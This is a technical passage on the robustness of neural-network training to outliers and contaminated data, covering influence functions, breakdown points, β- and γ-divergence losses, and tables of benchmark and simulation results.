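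Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate estimate of the proximal Bregman response function, which differs from the effect of retraining without the example. To compute this function, we continue training from the fitted weights with an objective that raises the loss on the removed example, keeps the other predictions near their current values, and penalises movement of the weights. Under squared error, the term that keeps predictions near their current values is the squared difference between new and current predictions, so the objective doesn't use the other examples' targets.

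The table gives the Pearson correlation between influence estimates and each kind of response, measured by the change in test loss on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from the fitted weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected ReLU | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
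| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, measured correlations would often reach 0.4 or −0.4 even if the true correlation were zero, so the differences between networks in the first two columns mean little. The values in the third column are consistently high. For logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions, the correlation with retraining was 0.999.

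Bae and colleagues found much lower correlations with retraining than Basu and colleagues did for small networks. Part of the reason may be that Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random, while Basu and colleagues tested the examples with the highest estimated influence. Removing a typical example has a small effect, which other differences between training runs can more easily hide. Basu and colleagues also found poor correlations for less influential examples.

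None of these experiments tests boundedness directly. They remove examples from ordinary data sets, whereas the gross-error sensitivity depends on the worst possible point, which could be far outside the data. The high correlations in the third column also may not hold for β-weighted training, because the proximal Bregman response requires a loss that is convex in the network's output, and the robust Gaussian β-loss is not convex for residuals larger than σ/√β.

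Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates on language models similar to GPT-2, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed all sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, trained a second model without them, and checked that this model, unlike the first, had not learned the construction or fact. They then looked at whether influence estimates for the first model picked out the removed sentences. On average, the estimates identified relevant training data, but the sentences estimated to be most influential didn't always contain the construction or fact.

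Sindlinger and colleagues also scale the gradients to unit length, so that a few very large ones don't dominate the ranking. Each score is then a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 no matter how far the example would move the weights. This bound comes from the scaling, so it isn't evidence that the model's influence function is bounded.

### Bayesian influence without a Hessian

A distribution over weights avoids the need to invert the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of a training example on a quantity φ as the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with the example's weight. This rate is

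−Cov(ℓ_i(θ), φ(θ))

where the covariance is over the posterior and φ could be a prediction or the loss on a test point. It exists even in flat directions, provided the variances are finite.

The full posterior of a large network is too difficult to sample, and users generally want to know about one trained network. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian centred at the trained weights, with precision γ (one divided by the variance). A larger γ keeps the distribution closer to those weights. They sample from it by taking noisy gradient steps and record the losses along the way. To leading order, the result agrees with the damped influence function, and the remaining terms capture curvature that the classical formula omits.

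Kreer and colleagues report that their method predicts the results of retraining as well as the best classical approximations, and often better. It works with any differentiable network, while the leading approximation to the Hessian, EK-FAC, covers only linear and convolutional layers. But they caution that accurate sampling is hard when the loss has flat directions, and that there is no rigorous method yet for choosing γ.

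This is the same covariance formula that, at β = 0.1, limited the effect of one added example on the predictive mean to five posterior standard deviations. The limit also applies to the local version, with local standard deviations in place of posterior ones, even when the Hessian is singular. Under squared error, the Bayesian influence can be unbounded.

The spike shows how much the choice of γ matters. The clean examples carry no information about k, so k has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/γ before we add the outlier. We then multiply the earlier formula for the average pull on an output weight by this variance. The table gives the largest influence on k over all targets, again at β = 0.1 and σ = 1.

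| γ | Damped influence function | Bayesian influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 19.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 192 | 17.4 |

As γ goes to zero, the damped bound grows without limit, but the Bayesian one never exceeds 19.2. The damped formula extrapolates from the slope at k = 0. The Bayesian formula averages over many heights, and at most heights the outlier is too far from the prediction to have much influence.

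Both bounds describe the neighbourhood of the clean fit. With γ = 0.01, an outlier 1,000 above the clean prediction raises the relative probability of fitting it by a factor of at most e^10, while the Gaussian lowers that probability by a factor of e^5000. The solution that passes through the outlier still has the lowest β-loss, but the local posterior practically excludes it.

### How the whole set of solutions moves

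In *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Wang, Wang and Ban study how far the whole set of solutions, rather than one chosen solution, moves when the training inputs change slightly and the targets stay fixed. They call the set Lipschitz-like near the trained weights if there is a constant κ such that every nearby solution for the changed data is at most κ times the size of the change away from some solution for the original data. κ therefore limits how fast the set can move as the inputs change.

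Their small example is the network f(x) = w₁w₂x, trained on the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 2 fits both points, so the solutions form a curve and the Hessian is singular. If the inputs become 0.8 and 1.6, the solutions move to the curve w₁w₂ = 2.5. From the original weights (1, 2), the nearest new solution is about 0.215 away. A linear calculation that allows for a singular Hessian gives a step of length 0.179, and taking that step lowers the loss from 0.4 to about 0.012.

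Wang and colleagues proved the Lipschitz-like property for each layer of a fully connected ReLU network trained with squared error, if the network can fit the data exactly and a matrix of derivatives has full rank. They also applied the linear calculation to a ResNet-56 image classifier, which the theorem does not cover. After they altered one training image, the loss on the altered image was 0.0041 with the original weights and 0.000019 with the estimated new weights.

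In their formula, κ is the size of the derivative of the prediction with respect to the input, divided by the size of its derivative with respect to the layer's weights. For one example fitted by max(0, wx) with w = 1, this is 1/x, which is 0.1 at x = 10 and 0.001 at x = 1,000. A distant example has a small κ because its prediction is very sensitive to w, so a tiny change in w is enough to fit it again after its input shifts. The same sensitivity makes the influence function under squared error grow with distance.

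A finite κ limits how far the solutions move per unit of change in the data, but it does not guarantee bounded influence, because a large enough change can still move them any distance. The sample mean, for example, moves by only 1/n per unit shift of one observation, yet its influence function is unbounded. Wang and colleagues' theorem also covers only small changes around a given data set, so it gives no limit for an outlier at an arbitrary distance.

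## Contamination by more than one point, and results on contaminated data

The influence function describes the effect of an infinitesimal share of bad data, but 10% or 30% of a real training set may be wrong. The usual measure of resistance to such shares is the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction m/n for which replacing m of the n data points with arbitrary values can make the estimate arbitrarily large. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean, because replacing one point is enough, and about one half for the median.

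### Bounded influence without a high breakdown point, and the reverse

The median has bounded influence and the highest possible breakdown point, but bounded influence doesn't guarantee a high breakdown point. One example is the mean of a sample after dropping the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of the values. Its gross-error sensitivity at the standard normal distribution is about 2.4, so its influence is bounded. But its breakdown point is only 1%, because if more than 1% of the values are huge, some of them survive the trimming.

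A regression with a bounded loss shows the reverse. In the earlier example of a line with slope 2, fitted to 100 clean points with β = 0.1, the influence function was unbounded over all input-target pairs, yet one added point could move the slope by no more than about 0.45. If we add m points anywhere, the slope with the lowest total loss differs from 2 by at most

√(−20 · ln(1 − m/100))

This limit is 3.7 for 50 added points and 9.6 for 99. With 100 added points, which make up half the enlarged sample, the slope can take any value.

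A ReLU network can have bounded influence and still have a very low breakdown point. For example, a network with one hidden unit can be trained on 50 inputs evenly spaced from −10 to 20, with targets given by f(x) = 2 + 1.5 · max(0, 1 + x). Training with absolute error bounds the influence of a corrupted target on the weights. If the target at x = 20 is corrupted upwards, the network can still fit it exactly by predicting a constant for the other 49 inputs and bending upwards just before x = 20. This fit has a total error of 445, so the fit with the lowest loss must predict a value within 445 of the corrupted target at x = 20. As the target goes to infinity, so does the prediction, and the breakdown point is therefore 1/50.

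### A 50% breakdown point for β-weighted networks

Ghosh and Jana's Theorem 5.1 gives their method a breakdown point of 50% for 0 < β ≤ 1 and of zero for β = 0, which is maximum likelihood. They define breakdown using the predictions because the weights are not unique. A fit breaks down if its largest prediction at the training inputs, or its estimated noise scale σ, goes to infinity. The result for β = 0 can depend on including σ. With Laplace noise and a network that predicts a single constant, the maximum likelihood prediction is the median, which resists almost 50% contamination, but the estimate of σ is a mean and breaks down.

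The theorem assumes that the genuine data follow the model. It also assumes that the contamination has a density and that its mass eventually leaves every bounded interval, as happens when a normal distribution's mean goes to infinity. Contamination affects only the targets, so the theorem does not cover corrupted inputs.

A less obvious condition is that the contaminated share is the same at every input, so that each input keeps a majority of genuine targets. A real data set with one target per input can't meet this condition if any target is corrupted. Suppose we corrupt the 18 rightmost targets in the example with 50 inputs, placing them on a steep line that starts just after the last clean input. With σ fixed, ignoring an example completely adds 1/β to the loss. A network that keeps its prediction at 2 until the steep line begins fits the 18 corrupted targets and the 15 clean ones to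 the left of −1, and its loss on the other 17 is at most 17/β. As the line becomes steeper, any network with bounded predictions has a loss of about 18/β on the corrupted targets. So 36% contamination is enough to break this network, for any β. A single corrupted target can break a network flexible enough to fit every example exactly.

The theorem also needs a condition on how tightly the contamination clusters. Suppose a fit captures a share s of the targets, whose spread around the predictions is τ, and the remaining targets are infinitely far away. Apart from constants, its average β-loss under Gaussian noise is

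σ^(−β) · [(1+β)^(−1/2) − (1+1/β) · s · (1+βτ²/σ²)^(−1/2)]

Suppose β = 0.5 and 60% of the targets are genuine, with a spread of 1. The other 40% come from a normal distribution with a spread of 0.1 and a mean that goes to infinity, which the stated conditions allow. The lowest loss is −0.67 for a fit to the genuine targets and −0.71 for a fit to the distant cluster, where σ falls to about 0.18. The predictions therefore follow the contamination at a share of 40%, so the theorem can't hold as stated. With tighter clusters and no lower limit on σ, the share of contamination needed for this falls towards 27%, the share of exact fits at which the loss has no minimum. If the contamination is Gaussian and at least as spread out as the genuine noise, the clean fit has the lower loss for any share of contamination below half.

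A high breakdown point doesn't limit the damage from outliers at moderate distances. For a constant prediction with β = 0.5 and σ fixed at 1, 45% contamination has practically no effect when centred 10 noise standard deviations away, but moves the fit by almost 1 standard deviation when centred 3 away. The least-squares fit would move by 4.5 and 1.35 standard deviations respectively, so β-weighting helps in both cases, but far less when the contamination is close.

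Finally, the theorem describes the exact minimum of the loss, while training may stop at a different stationary point.

### Breakdown during training

Werner instead defines breakdown through the weights. A network breaks down if some contaminated data set can make its weights grow without bound as training continues. The definition excludes early stopping because clipping the gradient or using only its sign limits the size of every step, so any network trained this way would seem robust if training stopped soon enough.

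Werner states that one corrupted target can break a regression network if the loss is unbounded and its gradient doesn't return to zero. This would cover squared error, absolute error and Huber's loss, with or without clipping. A single target can produce a gradient of any size under squared error. Werner argues that even when the gradient is bounded, the outlier adds a constant pull at every step, so the output weights eventually diverge.

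The second argument leaves out the clean examples, which counteract the outlier as the weights move. For example, if the output bias is the only free weight, training with absolute error finds the median, which one point can't move arbitrarily far. Werner's framework includes this case because it allows weights frozen at zero. The conclusion does hold for networks whose fitted function can bend towards the outlier, as the one-unit network's does.

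Trimming raises the breakdown point. Werner gives a breakdown point of (n − h + 1)/n when each step averages only the h smallest of n gradients, so keeping 75 of 100 gives 26%. This result assumes the data stay fixed during training. If someone can change half the targets after every epoch and keep them just above the current predictions, those examples always have the smallest losses. Trimming then removes the unaltered half of the data, and the weights drift without limit.

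For corrupted inputs, Werner again obtains 1/n, but only if the error signal reaching the first layer doesn't shrink too quickly as the input grows. A ReLU unit that the outlier switches off doesn't meet this condition, so there is no general result for ReLU networks.

These results aren't directly comparable with Theorem 5.1. Because of the rescaling symmetry, a ReLU network's weights can diverge while its predictions stay the same. Werner counts this as breakdown, but Ghosh and Jana don't.

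### Why the γ-divergence should cope better with heavy contamination

Under the β-divergence, outliers inflate the estimated σ even when their weight is zero. At β = 0.5, distant outliers make the estimate too large by 4% when they make up 10% of the data, 9% at 20%, 16% at 30% and 26% at 40%. A larger σ also increases the weight of moderately wrong targets.

With the γ-divergence, the estimate of σ stays correct at all of these shares. This is the reason to prefer it under heavy contamination, but the estimate stays correct only if the outliers remain improbable under the fitted model. The γ-divergence is more vulnerable than the β-divergence to a tight, distant cluster of outliers. With 40% contamination and γ = 0.5, fitting the cluster gives a lower γ-loss than fitting the genuine data if the cluster's spread is less than 0.30 times that of the genuine noise. For β = 0.5, the corresponding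 limit is 0.11.

When β = γ, any difference between the two methods in Gaussian regression has to come from estimating σ or, in Bayesian training, from the balance with the prior.

### Variational inference on contaminated benchmarks

Futami and colleagues compared the two divergences on public data sets, contaminating both inputs and targets in 0%, 10% or 20% of the training examples. For regression they used ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. They chose β and γ by cross-validation. The table gives the root mean squared test error. "Student-t" means ordinary variational inference with Student-t noise.

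| Data and outliers | Ordinary | Student-t | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, 0% | 8.87 | 7.34 | 7.58 | 7.34 |
| Concrete, 10% | 15.7 | 8.94 | 8.11 | 8.26 |
| Concrete, 20% | 16.8 | 11.1 | 8.15 | 9.25 |
| Powerplant, 0% | 4.41 | 4.43 | 4.37 | 4.45 |
| Powerplant, 10% | 6.44 | 4.54 | 4.39 | 4.47 |
| Powerplant, 20% | 9.97 | 4.56 | 4.41 | 4.53 |
| Protein, 0% | 5.61 | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.79 |
| Protein, 10% | 6.13 | 4.92 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
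| Protein, 20% | 6.14 | 4.98 | 4.96 | 4.95 |

Both divergences did far better than ordinary training on the contaminated data. The Student-t method was nearly as good on the two larger data sets, although its influence function is also unbounded over all pairs when the weights are fixed. On the concrete data, which has only 1,030 examples, its error at 20% contamination was 11.1 with a spread of 3.78 between runs, compared with 8.15 and 0.99 for the β-divergence. At the higher contamination level, the γ-divergence did better than the β-divergence only on the protein data, by 0.01.

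The classification results are less consistent. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, and the third column lists the highest score among four other robust methods.

| Data and outliers | Ordinary | Best rival | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 0% | 90.9 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Spam, 10% | 76.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Spam, 20% | 60.6 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| EEG, 0% | 72.8 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
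| EEG, 10% | 56.0 | 67.9 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| EEG, 20% | 56.0 | 67.4 | 56.0 | 72.2 |
| Covertype, 0% | 65.2 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 73.4 |
| Covertype, 10% | 60.2 | 74.4 | 65.7 | 72.4 |
| Covertype, 20% | 56.4 | 71.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 |

At 20% contamination on the EEG data, the β version scored 56.0, the same as ordinary training, while the γ version scored 72.2. One of the other robust methods also scored 56.0, so the networks with this score may have learned to give almost every example the same label. A bounded influence function did not protect the β version here.

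The experiment doesn't establish why γ did better. Attributing the advantage to γ's treatment of heavy contamination requires outliers to be improbable under the model, but a classifier with 76% to 80% accuracy on uncontaminated data probably isn't confident enough to make most wrong labels improbable.

The averages for ordinary training on the spam data can also be misleading. At 20% contamination, the mean accuracy is 60.6 with a spread of 48.3. If that spread is a standard deviation, it is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100 with this mean. Nearly all runs must then have scored close to 0 or 100, so the average doesn't describe a typical run.

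### Simulations with up to 30% contamination

Ghosh and Jana tested their method on seven known functions, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each. They corrupted 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples at random. Random corruption is closer to the theorem's equal shares than corrupting neighbouring examples would be. They measured the squared error on clean test data.

One function is a wave on the interval from 0 to 1 that oscillates faster towards one end. The noise had standard deviation 0.1, and the errors in corrupted examples had mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Noise in the test targets alone contributes about 0.01 to every error in the table.

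| Training loss | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0126 | 0.0702 | 0.2013 | 0.4102 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0132 | 0.1156 | 0.3148 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 | 0.0140 |
| β = 1 | 0.0164 | 0.0162 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |
| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0148 | 0.0173 | 0.0256 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0149 | 0.0243 | 0.0667 |
| Tukey | 0.0132 | 0.0130 | 0.0137 | 0.0181 |

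Tukey's loss is constant for large errors, so its gradient redescends to zero. At 10% contamination, it did slightly better than any choice of β, but at 20% and 30%, β = 0.3 was best.

This network had five hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and 10,351 weights for 800 examples. It may have been able to fit every outlier, and an exact fit would have given the lowest β-loss for a fixed σ. With β = 0.3 the test error hardly rose, so training must have stopped at a solution largely unaffected by the outliers. Neither the influence theorem nor the breakdown theorem predicts this result.

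Theorem 5.1 gives β = 0.1 the same breakdown point as β = 0.3, yet β = 0.1 failed at 20% contamination. A calculation with a constant prediction suggests why. In units of the genuine noise, the corrupted errors have mean 20 and standard deviation 10. At β = 0.1 and 20% contamination, the fit to the genuine data has a loss of −7.55, again leaving out constants. A second fit, which treats the outliers as ordinary noise by making σ about eight times too large, has a lower loss of −7.69. It shifts the prediction by about 0.29, which would give a test error of about 0.09, not far from the measured 0.116. At 10% contamination, and for β = 0.3 at 30%, the fit to the genuine data has the lower loss. The theorem does not determine which fit has the lower loss here because these outliers are at a finite distance.

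The most severe test replaced the inputs as well as the targets. Genuine inputs came from a square with sides of length 2, and corrupted inputs from one with sides of length 20. The network had 30 hidden units with GELU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. At 30% contamination, the test error was 0.230 for squared error, 0.224 for Huber's loss, 0.0126 for Tukey's and 0.0080 for β = 0.3. β = 0.1 failed again, with an error of 0.0913, although it had been the best β at 20% contamination.

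Tukey's loss was far less reliable on a third task, fitting a ReLU network with ten hidden units to 100 examples of a spiral function. At 10% contamination, its error was 0.0639, compared with 0.0325 for squared error and 0.0118 for β = 0.3.

The comparison provides little evidence about trimming. Least trimmed squares, which is supposed to discard the examples with the largest errors, has exactly the same scores as ordinary squared error on the wave function at every contamination level, so the rule for choosing how much to trim seems to have removed nothing.

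Werner's simulations tested fixed trimming rates of 10%, 25% and 50%, along with squared error, Huber's loss and Tukey's loss. Trimming 25% or 50% of the examples was highly competitive throughout. Huber's loss did well with logistic units when the targets were scaled between 0 and 1, unless there were many outliers. Squared error sometimes produced test errors a million or more times larger than those from the robust losses, even in some cases where training had converged. Werner recommends Huber's loss or trimming.

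Werner found Tukey's loss unsuitable for training networks, but in Ghosh and Jana's simulations it was the strongest competitor to their own method overall. Werner kept the cut-off at 4.685 regardless of the size of the residuals. If every residual exceeds the cut-off, all the gradients are zero and training stops. In the hardest settings, some networks stopped after one or two epochs. Ghosh and Jana's method starts with a σ based on the median size of the initial residuals, which keeps many of them within the range where the gradient is appreciable. It is therefore important to scale the cut-off to the residuals when using any redescending loss.

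### Real data without added outliers

Ghosh and Jana also used three real data sets without adding contamination. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and measured squared error by ten-fold cross-validation, leaving out the largest 20% of test errors. The airfoil and Boston figures are multiplied by 100.

| Training loss | Airfoil noise | Concrete strength | Boston house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
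| Squared error | 0.145 | 14.04 | 0.172 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.120 | 13.56 | 0.156 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.113 | 11.45 | 0.144 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.119 | 10.95 | 0.145 |
| β = 1 | 0.142 | 13.93 | 0.172 |
| Absolute error | 0.126 | 11.63 | 0.153 |
| Tukey | 0.114 | 12.08 | 0.150 |

The best β performed better than the other methods on all three data sets, but on the airfoil data it improved on Tukey's loss by less than 1%. A poor choice of β performed worse than simpler methods. On the concrete data, for instance, absolute error performed better than both β = 0.1 and β = 1.

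These results probably overstate how well the β-loss performs. Ghosh and Jana selected the best β using the same cross-validation scores they report, so part of its lead could be due to chance. Leaving out the largest 20% of test errors also favours any method that ignores unusual examples, whether or not those examples are wrong. If the largest errors come from genuine but rare cases, such as very expensive houses, a method could score well on this measure and still predict those cases badly.

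### Heavy-tailed noise

Noise can also produce large errors without any separate contaminating process. *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2022) analyses how fast ReLU networks approach the true function when the noise is assumed only to have a finite p-th moment, for some p of at least 2. With p = 2, the noise has finite variance, but very large values can be much more common than under a normal distribution.

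Let δ be the network's width times its depth, divided by the square root of the number of examples. With light-tailed noise, the part of the error due to noise is of order δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. With heavy-tailed noise, the order is

- δ^(1 − 1/p) for least squares
- δ^(1 − 1/(2p−1)) for Huber's loss with the best cut-off.

For p = 2 and δ = 0.01, these orders are 0.1 and 0.046, compared with 0.01 for light-tailed noise.

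The best cut-off for Huber's loss grows with the sample size. If the noise is skewed, clipping at a cut-off c shifts the fit by up to about c^(1−p), while the random error grows like δ√c. Balancing the two gives the exponent above. If the noise is symmetric, clipping causes no shift, and a fixed cut-off achieves the same rate as it would under light-tailed noise.

The exponents strongly affect how much data a network needs. Suppose the true function has a single input and a bounded slope, and p = 2. If we tune the network's size, the total error falls like n^(−1/5) for least squares and n^(−1/4) for Huber's loss, compared with n^(−1/3) for least squares under light-tailed noise. Halving the error then takes 32 times as much data for least squares and 16 times as much for Huber's loss, compared with 8 times as much for least squares under light-tailed noise.

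This setting is much milder than the one for breakdown points. With a finite p-th moment, a share ε of the data can be outliers only up to a size of about ε^(−1/p). For p = 2, 1% of the data can be about 10 units away and 0.01% about 100 units away. The inputs also lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be distant outliers. Huber's loss can therefore improve on least squares here, even though one corrupted target can break a network trained with either loss.

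Fan and colleagues also prove that these rates can't be improved for networks trained with either loss. They do this by constructing a ReLU network that changes sharply near the outliers and so has a lower training loss than the true function. So the ability to approximate complicated functions also makes ReLU networks vulnerable to outliers.
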